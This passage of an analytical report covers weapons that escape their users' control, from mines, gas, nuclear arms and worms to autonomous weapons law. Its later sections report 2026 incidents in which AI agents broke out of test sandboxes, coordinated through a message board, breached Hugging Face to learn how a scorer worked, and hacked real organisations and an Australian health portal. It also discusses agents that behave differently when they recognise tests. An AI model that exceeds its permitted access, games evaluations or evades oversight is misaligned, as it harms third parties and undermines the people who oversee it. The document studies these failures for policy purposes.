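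Russia may also have returned nuclear weapons to Belarus, one of the republics whose independence had worried Washington in 1991. President Alexander Lukashenko said in December 2024 that Belarus held dozens of Russian warheads. Kristensen and colleagues had found no conclusive public evidence of this by March 2026, but satellite pictures showed a Cold War depot at Asipovichy with four layers of new fencing and an almost finished rail line. New housing nearby is probably for staff of the Russian 12th Main Directorate, so Russia seems to intend to keep custody of the weapons.

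Russia normally stores tactical warheads apart from their launchers, which makes them easier to guard. In December 2024 President Vladimir Putin spoke of keeping tactical forces on "constant alert", but Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that crews have fitted the warheads to missiles. Separate storage also helps in wartime, when missile bases may be attacked, as in early 2025, when probable Ukrainian drone strikes damaged two Iskander bases.

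### A new American missile for the sea

The nuclear Tomahawks that Pentagon civilians saved in 1991 stayed in storage until the Obama administration judged them redundant, and the Navy finished retiring them in 2013. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025) describes how the first Trump administration proposed a replacement in 2018, partly to press Russia into negotiating over its tactical weapons. Bush had instead given weapons up to encourage Moscow to follow. Russia has refused to negotiate, saying it needs the weapons to balance NATO's conventional strength.

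The Biden administration tried to cancel the missile, arguing that existing weapons could deter limited nuclear attacks. It also warned that nuclear missiles would take space from conventional ones and require more training and maintenance. The Navy had called the programme too expensive in its budget request for 2023. Supporters, including the general in charge of American nuclear forces, wanted a low-yield weapon that would already be near a crisis and would not need the visible preparation that bombers do. None of these arguments is about losing custody of the missile, which suggests that American officials still do not see custody as a serious problem with their own weapons.

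Congress kept the programme going and in 2025 provided $2 billion for the missile and $400 million for its warhead. The Navy must field the missile by 2032, two years earlier than Congress first required. The administration left the missile out of its budget request for fiscal 2027, which a senator criticised in ExchangeMonitor's *Fischer criticizes lack of SLCM-N funding, discourages reconciliation process* (2026). The omission did not cancel the project, and in ExchangeMonitor's *Williams* (2026), the head of the agency building the warhead says the 2025 money is keeping it moving and that he expects to seek more for fiscal 2028. The Senate Armed Services Committee also backed the missile in its defence bill for 2027, according to ExchangeMonitor's *SASC advances fiscal 2027 NDAA summary with SLCM-N language*.

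The Navy is working to fit the missile to Virginia-class attack submarines. Army Recognition's *U.S. Congress approves deployment of SLCM-N nuclear cruise missiles on Trump-class battleships* (2026) reports that a planned class of battleship will carry it too. That would put nuclear weapons on American surface ships for the first time since the early 1990s. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which opposes the missile, notes that Japan and New Zealand do not let nuclear-armed ships into their ports.

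## The legal ban on weapons whose effects cannot be limited

In 1907 governments agreed that a drifting sea mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it lost control of it. Since 1977 a much broader rule has banned attacks with any weapon whose effects the user cannot limit as the law of war requires. Governments have disagreed about which weapons this rule covers, and they needed separate treaties to ban poison gas, germs and anti-personnel mines outright. They now disagree in the same way about autonomous weapons. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

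### The one-hour rule of 1907

Mines that broke loose during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 went on sinking neutral ships after the fighting ended. In 1907, a conference at The Hague responded with a convention on automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. The convention required an unanchored mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stopped controlling it. An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose, and a torpedo when it missed. The full text is on the US State Department's history website.

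The time limit also restricted how far a mine could drift while still dangerous. A mine drifting at one metre per second travels 3.6 kilometres in an hour, so a captain who could not predict his mines' direction could still lay them at least that far from a shipping lane. The negotiators accepted that navies would lose control of drifting mines, and limited how long the danger could last. Governments applied the same idea to self-destructing landmines in 1996.

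The convention was weak in other respects. Its preamble acknowledged that a complete ban was not yet possible. States without suitable mines had only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", and the convention bound no one in a war unless every country fighting had joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, concludes that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war and does not cover modern mines that explode without contact. But the article finds that the convention influenced customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe they are legally required to.

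### Two tests for a weapon

The modern rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(4) bans attacks that are not directed at a specific military target. It also bans attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at such a target, or with weapons "the effects of which cannot be limited as required by this Protocol".

A weapon can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In 1944, Germany could aim a V-2 rocket at London but not at a particular barracks there, although the explosion was brief and local. A saboteur who put a contagious germ in a barracks' water supply would hit the intended target but could not stop the soldiers from infecting the town.

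The words "as required by this Protocol" matter because the law permits some civilian harm. Article 51(5) forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander therefore needs enough control over a weapon to estimate the harm and keep it within that estimate.

Article 51 protects civilians, so harm to the attacker's own soldiers does not count. The British gas that drifted over British troops at Loos would not have broken this rule by harming them. A weapon can also be illegal even if it is quite safe for its user. In the comparison of cases, the legal ban therefore raises P, the political and legal penalty attached to a weapon, but does not change H, the expected harm to the user's side.

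Lawyers also distinguish a weapon that is unlawful by nature from a lawful weapon used unlawfully. A soldier who fires a rifle into a crowded market commits a crime, but his army may keep its rifles. If a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, no commander may use it at all. This is hard to show, because almost any weapon could be used in an empty desert without harming civilians. The judgment then depends largely on which settings count as realistic, and a government that wants to keep a weapon can usually describe a setting where its use would be lawful.

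The United States, India, Israel and Turkey are among the states that never joined the Protocol. Jean-Marie Henckaerts and Louise Doswald-Beck concluded in a 2005 study for the Red Cross that the ban on weapons indiscriminate by nature is customary law and so binds these states too. The United States accepts such a ban. But the study found much less agreement about which weapons the ban covers. Governments had at various times described gas, germs, nuclear weapons, landmines, cluster bombs and the V-2 as indiscriminate, but the study found too little consensus to say that the ban outlawed all of them.

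Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". According to *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025), the prevailing view is that this duty is not customary law, so it binds only states that have joined the Protocol. The United States has not joined, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. No state has to publish its reviews, and the officials who carry them out work for the government that wants the weapon.

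### Gas, disease and landmines

Gas released from cylinders comes close to failing both tests, since its direction and reach depend on the wind. Gas shells are easier to justify, because a short-lived gas fired at an isolated gun battery might reach no civilians. The general rule would clearly forbid an attack like the German one on Armentières, where civilians were still living, but probably not every use of gas. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention no longer need to settle which uses the rule forbids, because the convention bans all chemical weapons.

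Contagious disease is the clearest example of a weapon whose effects cannot be limited. If each victim infects more than one other person on average, the attacker cannot set an upper limit on the harm in advance. Anthrax is a harder case because it does not normally pass between people. The legal objection to it has to rest on drift and persistence, as with gas, although the Sverdlovsk leak showed how far even a tiny release can drift.

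The rule is hard to apply to landmines. The victim sets off the mine, so it is debatable whether the soldier who laid it aimed it. A mapped, fenced and guarded minefield, like those India and Pakistan laid, may well meet both tests during the war. But it can become indiscriminate ten years later when the fence has gone, even if nobody has touched the mines. Article 51(4) concerns attacks, and it is unclear who is attacking a farmer who then steps on a mine.

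### The World Court on nuclear weapons

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion of 8 July 1996, the court held that states must never use weapons "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets", and that this principle binds every state. It also wrote that the destructive power of nuclear weapons "cannot be contained in either space or time".

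The court did not rule that every use of a nuclear weapon is illegal, although these two statements together seem to imply it. Britain had argued that a small nuclear weapon might kill few civilians if used against a warship on the high seas or troops in a thinly populated area. The court observed that no government had specified the precise circumstances that would justify such a use, or shown that it would not escalate. Even so, the judges did not think they knew enough to conclude that every use would necessarily break the law.

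The court concluded that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful, but that it could not say whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote decided it. Three of the seven who voted against it thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in all circumstances, so the tie does not mean that half the court wanted to permit them.

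The possible exception is difficult to justify under Article 51(4), because a state's desperation does not change where the fallout goes. The court was supposed to apply a rule about the weapon's effects, but it left room for V, the weapon's value to its owner. Governments had made the same allowance for mines, but they did so as part of a negotiated bargain.

### Why governments still needed separate treaties

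France told the court that a weapon could be illegal for being indiscriminate only if a specific rule made it so. Most governments and judges did not accept this, but it describes practice fairly well. Under the general rule, each government judges its own weapons and seldom concludes that one it values is illegal.

A treaty that bans a specific weapon takes less judgment to apply than Article 51(4). To decide whether a Claymore is lawful under the Ottawa Convention, an official needs to find out whether a soldier or a tripwire sets it off, and does not have to predict how many civilians it will injure. Such treaties can also forbid states to make and store a weapon, require them to destroy their stocks and provide for inspectors, whereas Article 51(4) covers only attacks. But they bind only the states that join them, and the heaviest users may stay out, as the United States, Russia and China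 did with mines.

### The Red Cross proposal on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that such a weapon need not use AI, and that a drone is not autonomous if a remote operator chooses the targets. The person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the Red Cross contrasts this with a bullet, which has a predictable path. An autonomous weapon may hit whatever it selects very accurately, so the legal difficulty is mostly how far the user can limit what it selects.

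In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people directly. Others would remain lawful within limits on their targets and on the area, duration and scale of their use. The ICRC accepts that existing law restricts these weapons but argues that new rules would give developers clarity and countries a common standard.

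The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) connects this proposal to the ban on indiscriminate weapons. It comments on a draft, then under negotiation in Geneva, that prohibited using autonomous weapons if nobody could anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. Another paragraph of the draft required the weapons to be predictable and reliable. The ICRC considers that these two provisions together put the existing ban into practice.

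The Red Cross also wanted to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus carrying troops is a lawful target, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. With mines, too, the situation can change between the user's decision and the harm, but over a much longer period. The paper's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people borrows from the Ottawa Convention's definition of a mine, and would cover any such weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact".

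The ban on targeting people would be easier to apply than the ban on unpredictable weapons. An inspector with access to the software could probably tell whether a weapon's target profile describes human beings. But predictability is a matter of degree, and each government would still decide whether its own weapon was predictable enough, which is the main weakness of the general rule.

The Red Cross cites a precedent for acting early, the treaty that banned blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread. The treaty is good evidence that governments can ban a weapon in advance, but it has little to do with control. A soldier can aim a laser very precisely, and governments objected to what the lasers did to the people they hit.

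### The view that existing law is enough

Russia argued the opposite at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. According to an automatic transcript (UN, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), its delegate said that existing law applied in full and that he saw no convincing argument for further prohibitions. He also said that states should decide for themselves what form human control would take.

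This position has a reasonable argument behind it. Article 51(4) applies to any technology, so attacking with an autonomous weapon is already illegal if an army cannot limit its effects as the law requires. A ban would also take away weapons whose effects the army can limit, which are lawful and perhaps more accurate than whatever replaced them.

The argument assumes that governments agree on what existing law requires of them, but they do not. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, agreed in September to wording that said what states "must" do. But according to another UN transcript, its delegate denied that this wording reflected settled customary law and said that each state had to follow it only as far as its own existing obligations went. Turkey also opposed using the text as the basis for a binding treaty. The history of gas and mines is another reason to doubt the argument,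 because governments that accepted general principles about protecting civilians still disagreed about those weapons until they negotiated specific bans.

### The Geneva talks of 2026

These negotiations took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the self-destruct rules for mines. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. An expert group had been working on a text since 2024. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called on states to limit which types of target a system could attack by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times. States were also to ensure that a system could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement, and that either people could deactivate it in time or it would disable itself.

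The group adopted its final report in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening it. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to design and development. A few weeks earlier, the Red Cross had described predictability and reliability as part of what put the ban on indiscriminate weapons into practice. The report still affirmed the need for human control and judgement, and restricted systems that cannot comply with the law of war. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate also complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

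By then 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 members of the Convention, a majority. In November seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening those negotiations at the Convention's review conference in Geneva. The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding agreement was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, Anews reports.

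Accounts differ on which states opposed binding rules. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, describes Russia as leading the opposition and says that diplomats found the Americans more willing to compromise. It also lists France among the states against a binding law, although France had told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. Some governments may have changed their positions, or support a treaty only when they expect another state to block it.

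The states that wanted a treaty could now negotiate one among themselves, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably get a stronger text, but the United States and Russia would not join. Their absence would matter more for autonomous weapons than it did for mines, because far fewer countries can build advanced autonomous weapons than can make a $3 mine.

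### What a legal review could establish about an AI agent

A government that wanted to arm an AI agent would first have to decide whether the agent needed a review under Article 36. Reinhold and colleagues think that the article almost certainly covers a system that identifies and attacks targets by itself, and that the review would have to include the system's software and sensors. Lawyers disagree about whether it also covers systems that only advise, so an agent that proposed targets to an officer might escape review, even if the officer approved nearly all of them. Changing the same agent's permissions could let it attack targets itself.

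The definition that the Geneva experts discussed would help here. Their chairman explained that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A general-purpose agent connected to a weapon could therefore meet it.

An agent's behaviour can change because the agent itself changes, for example by continuing to learn after deployment. Reinhold and colleagues describe proposals to monitor such systems continuously or review them again at intervals. They also consider it arguable that states should ban learning during use in weapons that choose and attack targets without human input. Even under such a ban, an agent could still act differently in a new setting. A reviewer can fire a few hundred shells on a range and learn roughly how they will scatter elsewhere, but an agent's conduct in one setting is weaker evidence of how it will act in another.

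The reviewer can be more confident about what the agent is physically unable to do. Suppose that a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, has a battery that lasts half an hour and carries one warhead. It cannot strike more than 50 kilometres from its launch point, and it cannot strike twice. More generally, the civilian harm cannot exceed

n × d

where n is the number of attacks the system can make and d is the greatest civilian harm that one attack could do within its reach. Nobody has to understand why the drone prefers one target to another to work this out. The negotiators of 1907 dealt with drifting mines in much the same way. The limit may still be too loose to be useful. Over open sea d might be close to zero, but over a city it could be far too high, and the reviewer would be back to predicting what the drone would choose.

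An agent that acts through computer networks is limited by its passwords, permissions and connections rather than by a battery, and it may be able to acquire more of them. If it can, n has no firm upper limit, and estimating the agent's effects is like estimating the spread of an epidemic. A bounded agent could pass such a review if something outside it enforced its limits. An open-ended agent would be much harder to approve because the reviewer cannot list what it might do.

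Any approval might also be out of date within weeks, since a new tool or a different instruction can change how an agent behaves. The December 2025 draft called for a new review after modifications that significantly change how a system selects targets or what effects it is expected to have. In September, France and the United States both said the experts had not settled the issue of reviewing modified systems. With an agent, it may be impossible to tell whether a change is significant without repeating most of the review.

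Even an open-ended agent would probably not count as unlawful by nature. Its government could point to some setting where it could do little harm to civilians, such as a battle between warships far from any shipping lane. Britain argued similarly when it defended nuclear weapons before the World Court. An honest reviewer might approve the agent only for that setting. The restriction would then depend on commanders respecting it, and other governments would have no right to know about it.

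## Computer worms and AI agents that went beyond their operators' limits

Governments had lost control of software before anyone built AI agents. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, and NotPetya, released in 2017, both spread to computers far from their targets, but no state publicly gave up destructive software as a result. In 2026, AI agents belonging to the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. They did so by finding ways of doing their tasks that their developers had not intended, not by copying themselves as worms do.

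### How a worm spreads

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Each copy searches for machines it can reach that have a weakness it can use. As with a contagious disease, the outbreak grows only if each infected computer infects more than one other on average. It continues until people repair the remaining vulnerable machines or the worm has infected them all.

A programmer who releases a worm has more influence over its spread than someone who releases a germ. He can cap the number of copies, confine the worm to one network or give it an expiry date. He can also let it spread widely but make the harmful part, the payload, run only on machines that match a description of the target. These are engineered limits, like the self-destruct timer on a mine. They are hard to test because he cannot try the worm on all the world's computers before releasing it. Once it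 is running on other people's machines, he usually cannot recall it.

### Stuxnet

Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged responsibility. The worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so Stuxnet had to spread by itself through portable drives and local networks to reach them.

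By September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, some 40 per cent of them outside Iran. The worm's developers had tried to limit its spread by programming it to infect only three computers from any one portable drive and to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. But the cap of three was a weak limit, because if each infected computer passed the worm to three more, ten rounds would bring the total to almost 89,000.

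The limit on the payload worked much better. The payload ran only where Stuxnet found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, so the worm did little harm to most of the computers it infected. The American oil company Chevron found Stuxnet on its network and reported no damage. This was still rebound, since the United States is thought to be one of the countries that made the worm. The worm's spread probably did more harm to its makers' secrecy, because it helped outsiders find the worm and publish how it worked.

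Accounts differ on how Stuxnet got out. American officials told the journalist David Sanger that a programming error let it escape from the Natanz plant on an engineer's computer. Symantec instead traced many infections to five organisations in Iran, which suggests that the attackers infected outside companies first to reach the plant. If so, Stuxnet was never confined to Natanz, and the attackers had accepted some spread in order to get in.

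### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 attackers distributed the NotPetya worm through an update to accounting software used by many Ukrainian companies. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but paying did not restore them. The worm spread from Ukrainian offices through company networks to the rest of the world. It severely disrupted the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug company Merck. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied responsibility.

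The usual damage estimate of more than $10 billion comes from a White House assessment whose calculations were not published. It is plausible, since American prosecutors put the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion in a 2020 indictment of six Russian officers.

NotPetya also hit Russian firms, including the state-controlled oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz. Rosneft said that switching to a backup system kept its oil production going. Whether the attackers wanted NotPetya to spread so far is disputed. They released it through Ukrainian software, which suggests a Ukrainian target, but they may also have wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. The Russian infections look more like carelessness. Russian criminals often write malware that shuts down when it finds a Russian keyboard setting, so an easy way to spare many Russian computers already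 existed.

NotPetya also involved a different loss of control. It used an attack tool that, by most accounts, the American National Security Agency had developed and then lost to thieves. The thieves published the tool in April 2017. Unlike a shell taken from a depot, software can be stolen by copying it, which leaves the original in place.

### Narrower tools and continued use

Russia did not give up self-spreading software after NotPetya. Eight months later, the military unit that the United States holds responsible for NotPetya attacked the Winter Olympics in South Korea with a program that spread inside the organisers' network. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, attackers used a worm there that spread only within local networks, and another program configured for one electricity supplier. But on the day of the invasion, an attack on a satellite network used by Ukraine's army also cut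 off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

Some of these tools were narrower than NotPetya. Their makers may have feared losing control of them, but they may also have wanted to avoid discovery, since a program that stays on a few machines is harder to find. Gauss, a spying program found in 2012, carried a payload that would unlock only on a computer with a particular configuration. This kept the payload from running on other machines and prevented researchers from reading it.

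The rule for comparing the cases predicts this pattern fairly well. An attacker who wants to disable one power company has a good controllable substitute for a worm in a narrow program. An attacker who wants to disrupt a whole country has less reason to accept limits, just as Syrian commanders did not need a precise gas when they regarded a whole town as the target. Russia apparently found the expected harm to its own side (H) small enough to tolerate.

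### Fixed instructions and chosen means

A worm carries out the instructions its author wrote. Some worms change their appearance to avoid detection, but an analyst who captures one copy can usually learn most of what the other copies will do. An AI agent has a goal and tools, and chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Two copies with the same goal may take different routes, and an agent may look for another route if one is blocked.

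This makes some engineered limits less useful. Stuxnet's programmers could specify which equipment would trigger the payload because they wrote the payload. An agent's developer has no comparable list of its future actions to check. The developer can forbid actions they have thought of or put barriers around the agent, but those barriers have to withstand a program that is good at finding weaknesses.

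AI agents are easier to stop than worms in one respect, because large models need specialised computers. The agents in the 2026 incidents ran on machines that their developers or evaluation partners controlled, so the operators could switch them off if they knew something was wrong.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a specified weakness and must use that weakness to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

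The agents crossed both limits, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They turned an internal service for installing software into a message board and found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Most of the activity came from a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate.

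Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and some 700 of them took part in the attack. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share used the board, but nobody knows how many of the others would have joined the attack if they had found the board.

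Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed there. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They then read the published description of the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag.

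Wijk and colleagues therefore think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, but it also reports that some continued the attack for days after they had the correct flag. The accounts are compatible if the agents first looked for answers and later tried to learn what the scorer would accept. OpenAI had not included the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack did not improve their scores.

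The task had a clear end point, which was a correct flag, but the agents carried on because they misjudged what would count as success. An agent with a narrow task can therefore behave much like one with an open-ended task. Better instructions might have helped, but some agents already recognised that they were outside their task. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal of finding a solution.

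This evidence about motive has limits. Wijk and colleagues had so much material to analyse that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. They inferred motives mostly from the reasoning that the agents they were studying wrote while working, which may omit some of what influenced those agents. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

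The attack spread among the agents somewhat as a worm spreads among computers, but the agents were not copying themselves. OpenAI had already started them, and they passed information and work to one another. Activity fell sharply after many of the runs ended early on 12 July, but stopping the rest took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models, but six days later it shut down another version it had missed.

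### The breaches Anthropic disclosed

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes tests with a similar assignment, in which a different kind of limit failed. Anthropic's Claude models had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a flag. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company providing the test environment. The models reached it through an open connection and gained unauthorised access to three real organisations.

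The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. In four runs it recognised that the systems were real and carried on. This did the most serious damage, since it gained access to several hundred rows of the company's working data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
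- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The second breach most resembles NotPetya, because the package harmed whoever happened to install it. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that the model had no prior information about, and the model used login details from that system to go further into the company's network.

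Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and says it found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This fairly describes how the breaches began. It is less convincing for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 kept going, although in two of them it had reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic also notes that only the newest model stopped on its own, but rightly warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

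### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent was researching spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of the state of Victoria when it entered an Australian government website, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the 'best'*. No one had asked it to attack anything, and OpenAI expected it to use public statistics. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. On 19 June 2026 it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

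The agent retrieved non-public data, read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the Australian defence minister said the portal held only aggregated data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the breach unacceptable because the agent had found a way around blocks on its access (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

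The Medicare agent did far less damage than the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but its behaviour is in one way more worrying. An agent told to break into computers may break into the wrong ones, but this agent had an ordinary research question and broke into a computer to answer it. Its conduct is also harder to dismiss as an isolated case, because TechRadar lists other Australian sites where OpenAI's agents went too far, including one that held records of past bushfires.

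### Test agents and military weapons

None of these agents was a weapon in military service, no commander had ordered an attack, and nobody was physically hurt. All three episodes happened during training or testing, with weaker safeguards than the companies' public products have. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms this for the Medicare breach. In Anthropic's case, the test environment was also misconfigured. Both companies say the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked what happened in their cybersecurity tests. They may be right, but the METR and Redwood investigation did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

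The incidents do not show how often an agent in regular use would break its limits either. Anthropic found six offending runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, but that total includes many runs in which the agent may never have encountered a real target. The share was much higher in the attack on Hugging Face, which nine in ten agents joined after several hours on the message board, but that figure covers only agents that had already found one another.

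Because safeguards were missing, these cases are a poor guide to how a chatbot will treat its customers, but they may be a better guide to military hacking. An armed force that wanted an agent to break into enemy networks would have to remove many of the same restrictions, and it might also want the agent to be persistent. It would send the agent into networks it did not control, where the agent would be harder to isolate than in a laboratory. But an armed force might choose a better-tested model than OpenAI's prototype and have people watch it more closely.

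### Who noticed the breaches

The time it took to notice varied greatly.

| Breach | First break-in | Developer found it | Delay | Had the victim noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Yes |
| Anthropic's three | From April | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | No, in the two cases known |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | No |

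Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. It had correctly concluded that an AI agent was responsible but did not know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI began to investigate on 19 July, after an alert about its own systems. It linked the alert to the attack the next day, when it found stolen login details and Hugging Face recognised some of them.

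OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, a team there saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same. OpenAI acknowledges that the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the agents overloaded the internal service on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests within three days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings. Some staff had seen the behaviour, but the leaders responsible for responding did not understand its significance.

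Anthropic began its search on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. The two victims it could reach had not detected anything. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a similar search of old records, then waited until 10 September to tell the Australian government. It emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach for nine days.

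## Failures that show and failures that stay hidden

An armed force can reject a weapon as uncontrollable only if its decision-makers know, or have good reason to expect, that it gets out of control. British commanders learned within minutes that gas did. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal, and the portal's owner had not noticed. A loss of control is visible if the user sees it in tests or early use, and hidden if the weapon seems to work until it fails seriously. AI agents are more likely than most weapons to fail in hidden ways, because their good behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to how they behave afterwards.

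### How soon failure appeared, and to whom

| Weapon | When the failure appeared | Who saw it | What the user did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas at Loos | Within minutes | The men who released it | Changed how it used gas |
| Long-lasting mines | Over months and years | The army's own patrols, then farmers | Most states gave mines up, decades later |
| Self-destructing mines in Kuwait | During clearance after the war | A contractor | Disputed the count and kept the mines |
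| Anthrax at Sverdlovsk | Within days, with a false explanation | Doctors and families in the city | Moved production and carried on |

At Loos it was obvious what had gone wrong, even without an inquiry. Mines were harder to judge, because each accident was obvious but the total built up slowly, often after the army that laid them had left. At Sverdlovsk the plant's managers presumably knew the cause, but secrecy kept it from anyone who might have objected. An AI agent could fail without even its owner knowing, which is worse for the owner than what happened at Sverdlovsk.

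An army may keep using a weapon even after seeing it fail. The British saw what happened at Loos and went on to release far more gas. American officials turned against biological weapons without having watched an attack get out of control, but they could reason from how contagion works. Nobody yet understands as well what makes an AI agent exceed its orders, so a military buyer would depend much more on tests.

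### What a clean test record proves

By the contractor's count, self-destructing mines failed far more often in Kuwait than the Pentagon had claimed they would, even though a mine cannot tell a test range from a battlefield. Tests can be an even weaker guide to how an AI agent will behave if the agent can tell when it is being tested.

Suppose an agent goes through n trials without once exceeding its orders. If its true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

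(1 − p)ⁿ

At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is the rate at which the chance of n clean trials would be 5 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so this limit is close to 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the tester can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. That may not be good enough, because an army that sent the agent on 10,000 missions could still face up to about 100 failures. It would need 30,000 clean trials to lower the limit to one in 10,000.

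All this assumes that the trials represent real use. Now suppose that the agent recognises nine trials in ten as tests and behaves differently in them. Those 270 trials show only how it behaves when it believes somebody is testing it. The other 30 are informative, and 3/30 is 10 per cent. If the agent recognises a share f of the trials, the limit becomes

3 / (n × (1 − f))

| Share of 300 clean trials recognised as tests | Informative trials | Highest failure rate compatible with the record |
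|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1% |
| Half | 150 | 2% |
| Nine in ten | 30 | 10% |
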